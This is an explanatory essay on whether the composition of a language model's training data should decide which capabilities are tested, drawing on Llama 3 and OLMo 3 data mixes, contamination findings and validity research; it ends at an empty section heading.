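# Using training data to decide which capabilities of a language model to test

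## What it means to derive evaluation criteria from training data

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The same model can translate a letter, write software or answer a question about a rash, so no developer or buyer can test everything it might do. Developers usually release models in families, such as Llama or Qwen, that include several sizes and successive versions. For each family, someone has to decide which abilities to test and what level of performance is good enough.

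One proposal for choosing which capabilities to test is to look at the training text. Models learn from data, so the make-up of the data should indicate what they can do. An evaluator would test a model on medicine if the text contained a lot of medicine, and would expect little of it in a language that the text left out. Other evaluators start from the job the model will do and ignore its training data. Knowing how training on text produces abilities helps in judging between these approaches.

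### How a model learns from text

Training starts with a very large body of text, the pretraining data. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Aalto University's course page *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, large models train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from sources such as books, websites and scientific papers. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to make the token that actually comes next a little more probable.

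The error on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that source *i* supplies a share *w*ᵢ of all the tokens and that the model's average error on that source is *L*ᵢ. Pretraining then works to reduce the sum

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ

Data composition is the share or amount of text from each source, subject or language. The best mechanical reason to care about it is that a source with a large share changes the weights more than a source with a small one. But training on a certain kind of text reduces the error in predicting that text, and predicting medical text is different from advising a patient. All the sources also adjust the same weights, so training on one can reduce the error on another.

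Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may respond with five more questions. All later training is called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. The fine-tuning examples, called instruction data, often pair requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check when answers can be verified, as in mathematics or code.

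A complete record of a model's training data would include token counts by source, language and subject, the filtering rules, the date of the newest text, the instruction data and the problems used in reinforcement learning. A few developers publish the training text itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

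### Criteria and benchmarks

An evaluation criterion is a statement of what a model should be able to do, and how well. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and it measures the criterion more or less faithfully. Chip Huyen (2024), in *AI Engineering*, a handbook for people who build applications on language models, gives an example from a fictional application. The builder needs a model that can write code. The benchmark is HumanEval, a set of programming problems; the score is the share of problems that the model solves at the first attempt; and the builder rejects any model that does not score above 90 percent. If HumanEval turned out to be a poor test, the builder would replace it and would still need code. (Psychologists use "criterion" in another sense, for an outside outcome against which they check a test.)

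### From a share of text to a test

Suppose a developer reports that 2 percent of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens was medical. The data-based argument then has several steps, each of which can fail. Training included 200 billion tokens of medical text, which is a lot of exposure, so the model has acquired some medical capability. The developer should therefore hold it to a medical criterion, and a benchmark of medical questions will show whether it meets that criterion.

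The 2 percent figure is doubtful because labels in a data record often name where text came from, and a category such as "web pages" may contain any amount of medical text. Percentages are also misleading for comparing models. Ten percent of a 500-billion-token corpus is 50 billion tokens, a quarter of what the hypothetical developer had. Developers also increasingly use distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student then benefits from the text the teacher was trained on, some of which may be relevant but missing from the student's own data record.

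A model's capabilities depend on more than its training data. Huyen names architecture and size alongside training data as limits on what a model can do in a domain, and two models of different sizes from the same family can train on identical text and differ greatly in capability. Post-training also affects what a model can do. So does the software around it, since a chatbot with access to the web or a hospital's database can answer from documents that weren't in its training data.

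Even if a model has the capability its training data suggests, the record of that data doesn't show who will use the model or how well it must perform. For example, a count of medical tokens can't establish whether the model should explain a leaflet to a patient or choose a dose for a newborn, or how many mistakes would be acceptable in either task.

The last step, from criterion to test, is especially vulnerable to contamination when the criterion comes from training data. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. The more text a corpus contains from a domain, the more likely it is to contain that domain's exam questions, so an evaluator who uses the data to decide what to test is more likely to choose contaminated benchmarks. Huyen's *Chapter 4. Evaluate AI Systems* describes a common case in which one team adds mathematics textbooks to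 the training data and another team builds a benchmark from questions in the same textbooks. OpenAI found 13 benchmarks with at least 40 percent of their content in GPT-3's training data. In an extreme example, a satirical 2023 paper, Rylan Schaeffer trained a tiny model only on benchmark data and got near-perfect scores.

Low scores can mislead as well. Huyen gives the example of asking a model for a poem in *lục bát*, a Vietnamese verse form. If the model fails, it may not know the form, or it may know the form but have failed to follow the instruction. An evaluator who expected the training data to lack *lục bát* would be tempted to accept the first explanation without checking the second.

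### Absence, presence and priority

People who reason from training data to tests may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need very different evidence.

The absence claim is that a model lacks a capability if its training data lacked the relevant domain. Suppose a museum wants a guide that can translate the inscriptions on its Roman tombstones. The staff rely on the absence claim if they reject a model without testing it because its training data contained no Latin. A single model that does well in a domain missing from its training data would refute the general claim.

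According to the presence claim, a model has a capability if its training data included much of the domain. For example, a tenants' advice line might hear that a model was trained on many leases and court rulings, and conclude that it can tell a caller whether the landlord may keep the deposit. Contamination lends the most false support to this claim, because the evidence that seems to confirm it, such as a high score on a legal exam, would also appear if the model had memorized the exam questions.

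The weaker priority claim is that data composition shows where testing will be most informative. For example, a hotel might have one afternoon to test a chatbot that will serve guests in French and Icelandic. The training data contained plenty of French but little Icelandic, so the staff spend the afternoon on Icelandic, where they are least sure of the result. They don't assume anything about how the test will come out. Huyen reports a similar real case. One model was more likely to make things up about the Vietnamese Mathematical Olympiad than about the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Huyen attributed to people mentioning the Vietnamese contest much less often. The resulting advice is to weight the benchmark toward the kinds of query the model tends to get wrong. However, Huyen found this pattern by examining outputs and gives no count of how often either contest appears in the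 data.

A test is informative when its result could change what somebody does, so the choice of test depends on who will use the result. For the hotel, that means testing the language with little training data. A developer who has just bought a large medical corpus would test medicine, because the score will show whether the corpus helped. The data record can rank domains by how much training data covers them, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to start with the most or the least covered. McCoy and colleagues start from the problem the model was trained to solve, and ask which tasks are common or rare in training text.

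Evaluators can also set priorities without a data record. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used a language model to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 tasks for them. Their method scores the model under test on a few capabilities and predicts its scores on the others from how similar their descriptions are. One version then repeatedly tests the capability with the most uncertain prediction and updates the predictions. The priority claim is worth little unless a data record adds something to a procedure like this. The record's clearest advantage is that it is available before anyone has run a test.

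### Huyen's Latin, and what comes first

The museum's reasoning has a well-known source in Huyen, who writes that a model that never saw Latin in training "won't be able to understand Latin". An earlier chapter, *Chapter 2. Understanding Foundation Models*, gives the general premise that models learn from data, so we can learn a great deal about their capabilities and limitations from that data. Out of context, this looks like advice to derive tests from the training data.

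Huyen's book recommends the reverse order, in which builders take their criteria from the application and define them before they build anything. The criteria fall into four groups: capability in the domain, quality of the generated text, ability to follow instructions, and cost and speed. Training data matters later, when the builder chooses among models. It is one of what Huyen calls hard attributes, which a builder cannot change or cannot practically change, such as a model's license or size. The builder first discards models with unacceptable hard attributes, then uses public benchmark results to shorten the list, tests the remaining models, and keeps monitoring the chosen one in use. The museum would therefore take its criterion from the tombstones and could at most use the data record to shorten the list of candidates.

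Even as a filter, the Latin rule is harder to apply than it looks, because it requires knowing that the model was never trained on Latin. Latin appears throughout English text, in legal maxims, species names, school mottoes and the words of the Mass. A data record that doesn't list Latin therefore doesn't establish that the training data contained none, and for any corpus scraped from the web it is safer to assume that it contained some. The museum then has to test the model on an inscription to find out whether that amount was enough.

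### The case for starting from use

For many years the two approaches gave the same answer. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measurement to Meaning* that early evaluators tested a system on data held back from the same distribution as its training data. A program trained on scanned digits, for example, was tested on other scanned digits. Training data was the right basis for the test because the program would never do anything else. This changed with general-purpose models, because people use them for tasks that nobody had in mind when collecting the training text.

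On the use-based view, evaluation criteria come from the purpose of testing. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that to call a system fit for purpose is to predict that it will perform acceptably on future instances of the task. The evaluator must therefore describe the future task and the ability it requires. A model's history may help explain a failure, but a hospital that wants its discharge letters summarized has the same requirements whatever data the model was trained on.

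The theory behind this comes from psychological testing. Mathematical reasoning, like depression, is a construct, an abstract quantity that no one can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. Content validity is narrower and concerns whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of that thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity before anyone treats its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Their example for content validity is AIME, a competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on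 AIME questions would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. In 12 percent of cases, the test items all came from readily accessible datasets, a practice known as convenience sampling.

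That last weakness also affects criteria derived from training data, because a pretraining corpus is itself largely a convenience sample of the text developers can get. A test that faithfully represented the medical part of a corpus might consist mostly of journal articles and health websites, while clinicians on a hospital ward work with hurried notes full of irrelevant detail.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, measured a gap of this sort. They took MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the United States medical licensing exam, and matched each question with ten real patient notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan named the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71 percent of the exam questions right and 28 percent of the real cases. Llama 3 got 54 and 48 percent, which put it sixth of seven models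 on the exam and first on the notes. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it got 29 percent of the matching cases right, hardly better than its 28 percent overall. For the other models the gain ran from 3 to 14 points. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and Alaa and colleagues admit that matching by drug or diagnosis may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. All seven models are also old by now, so we can infer little about current systems from these results. But because the exam and the notes are both medicine, knowing that a model's training text was rich in medicine would not have helped anyone choose between the two as tests.

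A more recent project shows what criteria from use look like in practice. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with social workers in American schools who ask chatbots for questions to raise with teachers. Together they wrote down who uses the chatbot, what a good response does, and what a realistic request contains. A good response picks out the people, observations and interpretations in the worker's account, and asks for clarification until it has enough detail. No corpus statistic would have produced that criterion. The definition also gives content validity a number:

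coverage = 1 − (1/|*G*|) Σ *p*(*n*(*g*))

Here *G* is the set of groups of situations that the definition implies, *n*(*g*) is the number of test items in group *g*, and *p* is a penalty that is largest when a group has no items and shrinks as the count approaches a chosen minimum. A test with no items that mention a child's guardian would therefore score lower. Six of the organization's social workers compared the resulting items with those from a simpler method and found them more realistic, but this does not show whether scores on the items predict how well a chatbot serves the workers.

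*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, describes draft guidance that also begins with defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, before covering how to run them.

The use-based approach requires a known use, which makes it hardest for the people who make the models. A social work organization has one use in mind, but a developer who releases a model family to the public has millions, and Salaudeen and colleagues call it intractable to create a tailored evaluation for every claim that someone might want to make. Testing is also expensive. Huyen reports that Stanford spent roughly $80,000 to $100,000 to run 30 models through one broad suite of benchmarks. Finally, a list of intended uses omits abilities that nobody intends. If the training text included detailed virology, a developer might well want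 a virology test even though no customer had asked for one, and the developer would learn about the virology text from the data record.

So the data-based argument may still have a role even if one accepts the whole case for use, and the size of that role is an empirical question. For some models, outsiders know a fair amount about both the training data and the abilities that emerged. For each of these models, one can write down the criteria that the data would have suggested and compare them with what testers and users later found, to see whether those criteria would have been the right ones.

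## Llama 3 and OLMo 3: from a published data mix to a list of criteria

Meta released the Llama 3 models in 2024, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (another word for weights). They are far behind today's best models, but Meta published both a data mix and a long list of test results for them, which makes them a good place to try the derivation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Roughly 50 percent of these were general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. Multiplying each share by the total gives the amount of text, and from there an evaluator might write these criteria:

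| Label in the mix | Share | Tokens | Possible criterion | Tests that Meta used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 50% | 7.8 trillion | Answers factual questions on many subjects | MMLU |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 25% | 3.9 trillion | Solves problems that take several steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Code | 17% | 2.65 trillion | Writes programs that do what the request asks | HumanEval, MBPP |
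| Multilingual | 8% | 1.25 trillion | Does the same in languages other than English | MGSM, translated MMLU |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. MATH has harder problems than GSM8K, MBPP contains short programming tasks, and MGSM has grade-school word problems in several languages.

The first criterion is especially loose. Meta used a classifier to sort web pages by the kind of information they contained, and reduced the share of kinds that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The published summary merges the other kinds into "general knowledge", so nobody can derive a criterion for medicine or law from it.

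### Small shares, large amounts

Multilingual text made up only 8 percent of Llama 3's training data, but that was nearly as much text as the entire Llama 1 corpus. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first Llama models trained on at most 1.4 trillion tokens. Their main multilingual source was a set of Wikipedia editions in 20 languages, including English. These editions supplied 4.5 percent of the tokens, or 63 billion.

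Code's share of the training data rose from 4.5 percent in Llama 1 to 17 percent in Llama 3, a factor of 3.8. The whole corpus grew by a factor of 11, so the number of code tokens grew by a factor of about 42, from 63 billion to 2.65 trillion. Llama 1's largest model, with 65 billion parameters, solved 23.7 percent of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 58.5 percent.

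We can't attribute all of that to the extra code, because Meta also used more text of every other kind and filtered it differently. Code may also help with more than programming. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) examined the hypothesis that code in the training data helps models reason step by step. Model size matters as well. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained with a similar recipe, solved 37.2 percent of the HumanEval problems. In one experiment, Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training questions at the end of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved.

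Token counts also include repeats. Llama 1 trained on its Wikipedia text 2.45 times on average, so those 63 billion tokens came from about 26 billion tokens of distinct text. Token length differs between models too. Llama 3 tokens average 3.94 characters of English and Llama 2 tokens average 3.17, so a trillion Llama 3 tokens contain about a quarter more English than a trillion Llama 2 tokens.

Touvron and colleagues themselves tried to explain a model's ability by its training data. Their largest model scored a few points below two rival models on MMLU. After seeing the scores, they suggested, only as a potential explanation, that it had trained on too few books and academic papers. It had 177 gigabytes of them, while the rival models had up to 2 terabytes of books.

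Google's Minerva models had extra training on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and Llama 1 had no such extra training. Their mathematics results would have been hard to predict from the training data. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva and the 65-billion-parameter Llama scored almost the same on GSM8K, at 52.4 and 50.9 percent, but on MATH, Minerva scored 27.6 percent and Llama 10.6. An evaluator with a single criterion called "mathematics" would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the test.

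### What Meta tested

Meta tested the finished Llama 3 models in six areas: general knowledge and instruction following, mathematics and reasoning, code, languages other than English, tool use, and long context. These include all four criteria in the table, so the data-based method appears to have worked.

However, Meta used benchmarks to choose the mix. It trained small models on candidate mixes, used them to predict how a large model would perform, and then tested a larger model on several key benchmarks. It set the amount of multilingual text by balancing English scores against multilingual ones. During the main run, it raised the shares of non-English and mathematical text to improve particular abilities, so no single set of percentages describes the whole run. An evaluator who derives tests from this mix is therefore partly reconstructing Meta's test plan. This helps show what Meta was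 aiming for, but agreement between the derived tests and Meta's is weak evidence that data composition is a good guide to what needs testing.

The obvious benchmarks for these criteria also have a contamination problem. Meta counted a test item as contaminated if enough of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in the pretraining data, and estimated how much the contaminated items raised the score. It flagged 85 percent of the items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and estimated a gain of 14 to 15 points. It flagged 52 percent of Natural Questions and estimated a gain of less than 2 points. Meta could make no useful estimate for MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP, which an evaluator would probably pick first to test general knowledge and code, because the overlap was too high.

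### Tool use, long context and languages

Tool use means calling other software while answering a question. The Llama 3 models learned to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a mathematics engine, and to call functions they had not seen before from a description. None of the four labels suggests tool use, because Meta taught it in post-training. Meta first fine-tuned the models on examples written by earlier versions of Llama 3, and human annotators then compared or corrected the new model's messages one at a time. Someone with the instruction data would have spotted tool use, since "reasoning and tools" made up 21 percent of the fine-tuning examples.

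Long context is also missing, but because the mix describes what the text is about and not how long the documents are. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Meta did most of the pretraining with a window of 8,000 tokens, because part of the computation grows with the square of the length. It then widened the window to 128,000 tokens in six steps, training on about 800 billion tokens. Before each increase, the model had to recover its scores on short texts and find every "needle", a fact hidden in a long document.

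The instruction data does include long-context examples, but they made up only 0.11 percent of the fine-tuning examples. They averaged about 38,000 tokens each, compared with 846 for all examples, so they supplied about 5 percent of the tokens. When Meta fine-tuned on short examples alone, the model lost much of its long-context ability. An evaluator who ignored every category with less than 1 percent of the examples would have dropped one that the model needed.

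The mismatch is reversed for languages, because the corpus covered more of them than Meta supported. Llama 3 officially supports eight languages, which are English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta's language classifier sorted documents into 176 languages. The final mix may not have included all of them, but Meta confirms that it trained on more than eight. It did not optimize the models or tune them for safety in the unsupported languages. Meta also trained the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on multilingual text, but intended them for use only in English. It added support for other languages in the July versions.

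An official language list is thus a product decision. People will still write to the model in other languages, and it may well answer them. The training data is a better guide here than the developer's list because it points to abilities that exist even though the developer hasn't promised quality or safety. But the 8 percent figure isn't broken down by language, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether to start with Dutch or Swahili.

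The code label has the same weakness. The finished 405-billion-parameter model solved 89 percent of the HumanEval problems in Python. On translated versions, it solved 82 percent in C++, 58 percent in shell scripts and 54 percent in C#. During development, Meta noticed a gap between common and less common programming languages, and attributed it to having less training data for the less common ones. The priority claim is most plausible here, because token counts for each programming language might have led outsiders to test the rarer ones first.

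### OLMo 3: a mix that anyone can open

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published the training text itself for OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. The last column below shows the number of tokens in the mix divided by the number in the cleaned pool they came from.

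| Source | Tokens | Share | Average passes over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

An evaluator would probably list scientific knowledge, code, mathematics and general knowledge in English. They would be unlikely to add a multilingual criterion, since the developers kept only web pages that contained English. Wikipedia and Wikibooks would not appear on any list ranked by share of the training data, although the model trained on an amount of their text equal to about two-thirds of everything they contain.

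The OLMo 3 mix is divided by source and Meta's roughly by topic, so the two are hard to compare. Meta used a classifier to find web pages with code, and its 17 percent code share probably includes them. The OLMo 3 mix also has many programming pages, but they are counted in its 4.51 trillion tokens of web text.

Because anyone can download the documents, an evaluator can go beyond the labels and count, for instance, how many are about medicine. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model scored 53.8 percent, while OLMo 2, its predecessor of the same size, scored 62.2. An evaluator who saw only the table might not have expected this drop, since the table lists 805 billion tokens of academic documents. On the science and technology part of MMLU, OLMo 3 scored higher than OLMo 2, with 70.8 percent against 64.7. The mix strongly favors web pages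 about science, mathematics and software, which may have left less room for pages about health, and counting the documents would be a way to check this.

Ettinger and colleagues used tests even more explicitly than Meta did to choose the mix. They trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixes and measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. For each task, they fitted a statistical model relating the result to the mix. Then they searched for the mix with the best predicted average across tasks, without repeating any part of the data more than about four to seven times.

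The OLMo 3 team also used its data plans to decide how to organize its tests. It collected 23,000 scores from 70 models and grouped together benchmarks that ranked the models in a similar order. After some adjustment by hand, it had six groups: multiple-choice questions on science and technology, multiple-choice questions on other subjects, questions that require a written answer, mathematics, code, and filling a gap in the middle of a program. The team wanted each group to match a kind of change it could make to the data. For example, adding code should improve programming in general, so a group of programming benchmarks is a better guide than any one of them. This is a good way for developers to organize testing because they have to choose between data mixes, a choice that a hospital comparing finished models doesn't face.

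### The last 2 percent

The table above leaves out a later stage that the developers call midtraining. It used only 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the amount in the main mix, but about a fifth of them were synthetic mathematics and another fifth were code. To see how much this stage mattered, Ettinger and colleagues ran it with two deliberately lopsided mixes. One had extra web text, questions and instructions, with no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The other had extra mathematics, code and reasoning, with no questions or instructions. The scores were:

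| Group of tests | Questions and instructions | Mathematics, code and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 |
| Filling a gap in a program | 0.1 | 37.7 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.1 | 69.6 |
| Written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 |

This is strong evidence that training data on a subject affects a model's abilities in that subject. Ranking domains by their share of the pretraining data can be misleading, however, because a small amount of text at the end can more than double a mathematics score. The main mix contained 409 billion tokens of code, but the developers only introduced programs with a hidden middle section in midtraining. Without these programs, the model could hardly fill gaps in code.

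High scores after this stage need careful interpretation, because the developers designed some of the data to resemble the tests. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, they generated 100 similar ones. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, and they removed the benchmark items they found in the midtraining data. But an evaluator who chose MATH because the data contained mathematics would be testing the model on problems similar to those it had trained on.

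Ettinger and colleagues guarded against this by keeping four benchmarks out of development. On their main mathematics tests, OLMo 3 32B scored 61.9 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0. On DeepMind Math, one of the held-out benchmarks, OLMo 3 scored 29.6 and Llama scored 40.3. OLMo 3 may have improved more on the tests used during development than in mathematics as a whole. On the held-out programming benchmark, however, it scored 21.8 and Llama scored 11.8.

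OLMo 3 also gives a clearer picture of long context than Llama 3 does. Its collection of academic PDFs included 22.3 million documents longer than 8,000 tokens, totaling 640 billion tokens. But the pretraining window was 8,192 tokens, so the model never processed more than that much of a document at once. The ability to handle long context came from a separate stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, with a window of 65,536. A presence claim based on document lengths would therefore have been wrong about the model as it stood after pretraining.

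### Topic or format

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) improved on a label like "web pages" by sorting the pages both by subject and by format. They defined 24 topics, such as health, history or software development, and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing or question-and-answer forums. A large language model labeled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels then sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

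The two sets of labels turned out to be almost independent. Wettig and colleagues measured this with normalized mutual information:

NMI = 2*I*(*T*;*F*) / (*H*(*T*) + *H*(*F*))

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about a page's topic, *H*(*F*) is the uncertainty about its format, and *I*(*T*;*F*) is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if topic and format are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For this corpus it was about 0.10.

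An evaluator with the list of topics would write criteria such as "knows history" or "answers health questions". With the list of formats, the evaluator might instead write "explains a procedure step by step" or "writes software documentation". Both lists would accurately describe the same text. The difference matters in practice because GPT-4 performed very differently on the medical exam questions and the patient notes, which have the same topic but different formats.

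Wettig and colleagues also looked for the mixes that would most improve scores on two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. They sorted the pages by topic and by format, and for each they trained 512 small models on different mixes and used the results to predict the best one. The predicted mixes for MMLU had more pages on science and technology, history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Those for HellaSwag had more pages on home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and above all more tutorials. They then trained models with a billion parameters on mixes meant to help with both tests. Changing the balance of topics lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.2, and changing the balance of formats raised it to 60.9. Sorting by topic alone would have missed the change that helped most on HellaSwag. The MMLU scores were all between 30 and 33 percent, when guessing gives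 25, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

The choice of categories can hide a subject. In this scheme, mathematics is part of science and technology, and cooking recipes count as tutorials. Grouping pages automatically by similarity doesn't solve the problem, because when Wettig and colleagues tried it, the groups followed topic much more closely than format. OLMo 3's developers used only the topic labels to balance their web pages, so an evaluator who wanted a breakdown by format would have to run the format classifier on the published text.

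### Matching labels for tests and text

Even with good labels for the text, someone has to connect them to test questions, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its questions demand. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, from the Chinese company Baidu, propose labeling both sides in roughly matching terms. Each test item gets four labels:

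- the background condition, meaning the information the model has to work from, such as a long passage, a table or only its own knowledge
- the task type, such as answering a factual question or writing code
- the solving operation, such as recalling a fact, comparing options or doing arithmetic
- the output constraint, meaning the form the answer must take for the scoring program to accept it

Training text also gets four labels, which describe its content, its discourse structure, the operations a model could learn from it, and how much material to learn from it contains for its length. A set of rules links the labels on test items to the labels on training text. If a model fails at questions that require counting under several constraints, for example, the rules might suggest text in which someone works through such problems. Li and colleagues call a group of test items with the same labels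 a capability slice, which is narrower than a benchmark and less noisy than a single question. They treat every rule as a source of hypotheses, which they have to test by training a model.

In one of the team's two cases, a software setting caused the problem, not the training data. After further pretraining, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half. Using the output labels, the team noticed that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. A setting in the training software had excluded the token that marks the end of a text, so the model was no longer learning when to stop. Correcting the setting raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44 with no change to the data.

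The other case concerned AIME, a mathematics competition. The model was weak at certain combinations of operations, such as keeping track of constraints while checking boundary cases. Li and colleagues selected synthetic training examples to match those combinations and kept the amount of instruction data the same. Before this, the model had solved two of the 30 problems from 2025 (6.67 percent) and none of the 30 from 2026, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. Afterwards it solved eight from each year (26.67 percent). The team had used its evaluation problems to find the weaknesses, so a new exam would be a better check.

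Both cases start from a failed test and work back to the training process, whereas deriving criteria from data goes in the opposite direction. These results don't show that the labels on a corpus could predict which slices a model will fail, but they do give an evaluator better terms for describing the data when trying to make that prediction. A count of texts that demonstrate a particular operation suggests which questions to ask, while knowing that a corpus "contains 3.9 trillion tokens of mathematics" suggests a benchmark at most.

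### What the newest open families publish

Such counts require the text itself, which a few developers still publish. One of the newest examples is Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss public institutions. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the release and lists every training dataset with its version and license. All the datasets are open to download. The developers have also released the fine-tuning data, preference data, training code and intermediate versions of the models. An evaluator can therefore examine the post-training data too, a step that would have revealed tool use in Llama 3.

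More complete records create new difficulties. The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, far more than anyone could test properly, so an evaluator would still need another reason to choose among them. Version 1.5 added images and audio, so its token counts cover more than text. The two model sizes also had different amounts of additional pretraining, about 4 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are increasingly rare and still less capable than the best models released only as weights. An evaluator therefore has much less information about most of the models a buyer might consider.

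## What developers and disclosure laws reveal about training data

For most models, unlike OLMo 3 and Apertus, an evaluator who wants to start from the training data has only what the developer chose to publish or what a law required it to publish.

Developers of closed models publish the least about their training data. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the dataset. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. The average score for data was 20 percent. BLOOMZ, the product of an open research collaboration, scored 60 percent and Meta's Llama 2 scored 40, but Anthropic, Amazon and two other companies scored zero.

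### An audit of 41 models

Training data should be easier to learn about when a model's weights are downloadable. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 entries for such models, from 17 families, against 24 pretraining indicators from the index's 2025 edition. Some entries cover several variants that share documentation. For 27 entries, the developers had released the weights and little else. For the other 14, they had also released training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it.

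ChatGPT extracted evidence from technical reports and related official documents and proposed a score of 1 or 0 for each indicator. Both authors then checked every score against the sources. Because the second author worked from the first author's records, the audit has no independent measure of how often two people would agree. Both authors may also have missed evidence that ChatGPT overlooked.

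The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Models with only open weights scored between 1 and 10, and the more open ones between 14 and 18. That gap is partly automatic, since releasing code and data earns points. Four of the indicators matter most for deriving tests:

| Indicator | What the developer must report | Open weights only (27) | Open code and data (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | The amount of data, to one significant figure | 23 | 14 |
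| Language composition | The share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, and how the developer identified languages | 2 | 0 |
| Domain composition | The share of each main domain, in more detail than "internet data" | 0 | 3 |
| Train-test overlap | The overlap with training data for every capability test the developer reports | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 entries that met the criterion for data size, only five also met the criterion for language or domain composition. An evaluator can therefore usually find the total number of tokens, but not the shares needed to calculate how many are in each language or domain.

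Only Llama 2 and the first Falcon models, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, met the language criterion. Both date from 2023, and no newer model in the sample met the criterion, including the next release in each family. OLMo 3 and two versions of K2, from the LLM360 project, were the only models to meet the domain criterion.

Islam and Zaman mostly included models that had a technical report, which favors well-documented releases. Their results may therefore be better than an evaluator would find by picking open models at random.

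### Why published percentages can score zero

A zero in the audit means the evidence didn't meet the whole requirement. The developer may still have published something useful, and may well have done the work without describing it.

Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3 zeros for domain composition, language composition and overlap, although Meta published some information about each. Meta's four percentages describe broad training categories, not the domains in the corpus. Meta described how it identified languages but didn't publish each language's share. The rule for overlap requires a figure for every capability test, and Meta's contamination analysis didn't cover them all.

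The rule on overlap is so strict that a score of zero is little evidence of whether a developer was careful. The strict rule on domains seems fair from an evaluator's point of view, since Meta's percentages did not provide a criterion for medicine or law.

A zero matters less for the most open models, because evaluators can get the missing information from the training data themselves. Apertus, for example, failed the language criterion, but anyone can download its data and count the languages, which takes only some computing time. Nobody outside the company can do this for a model with only open weights.

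### From seven sources to four categories

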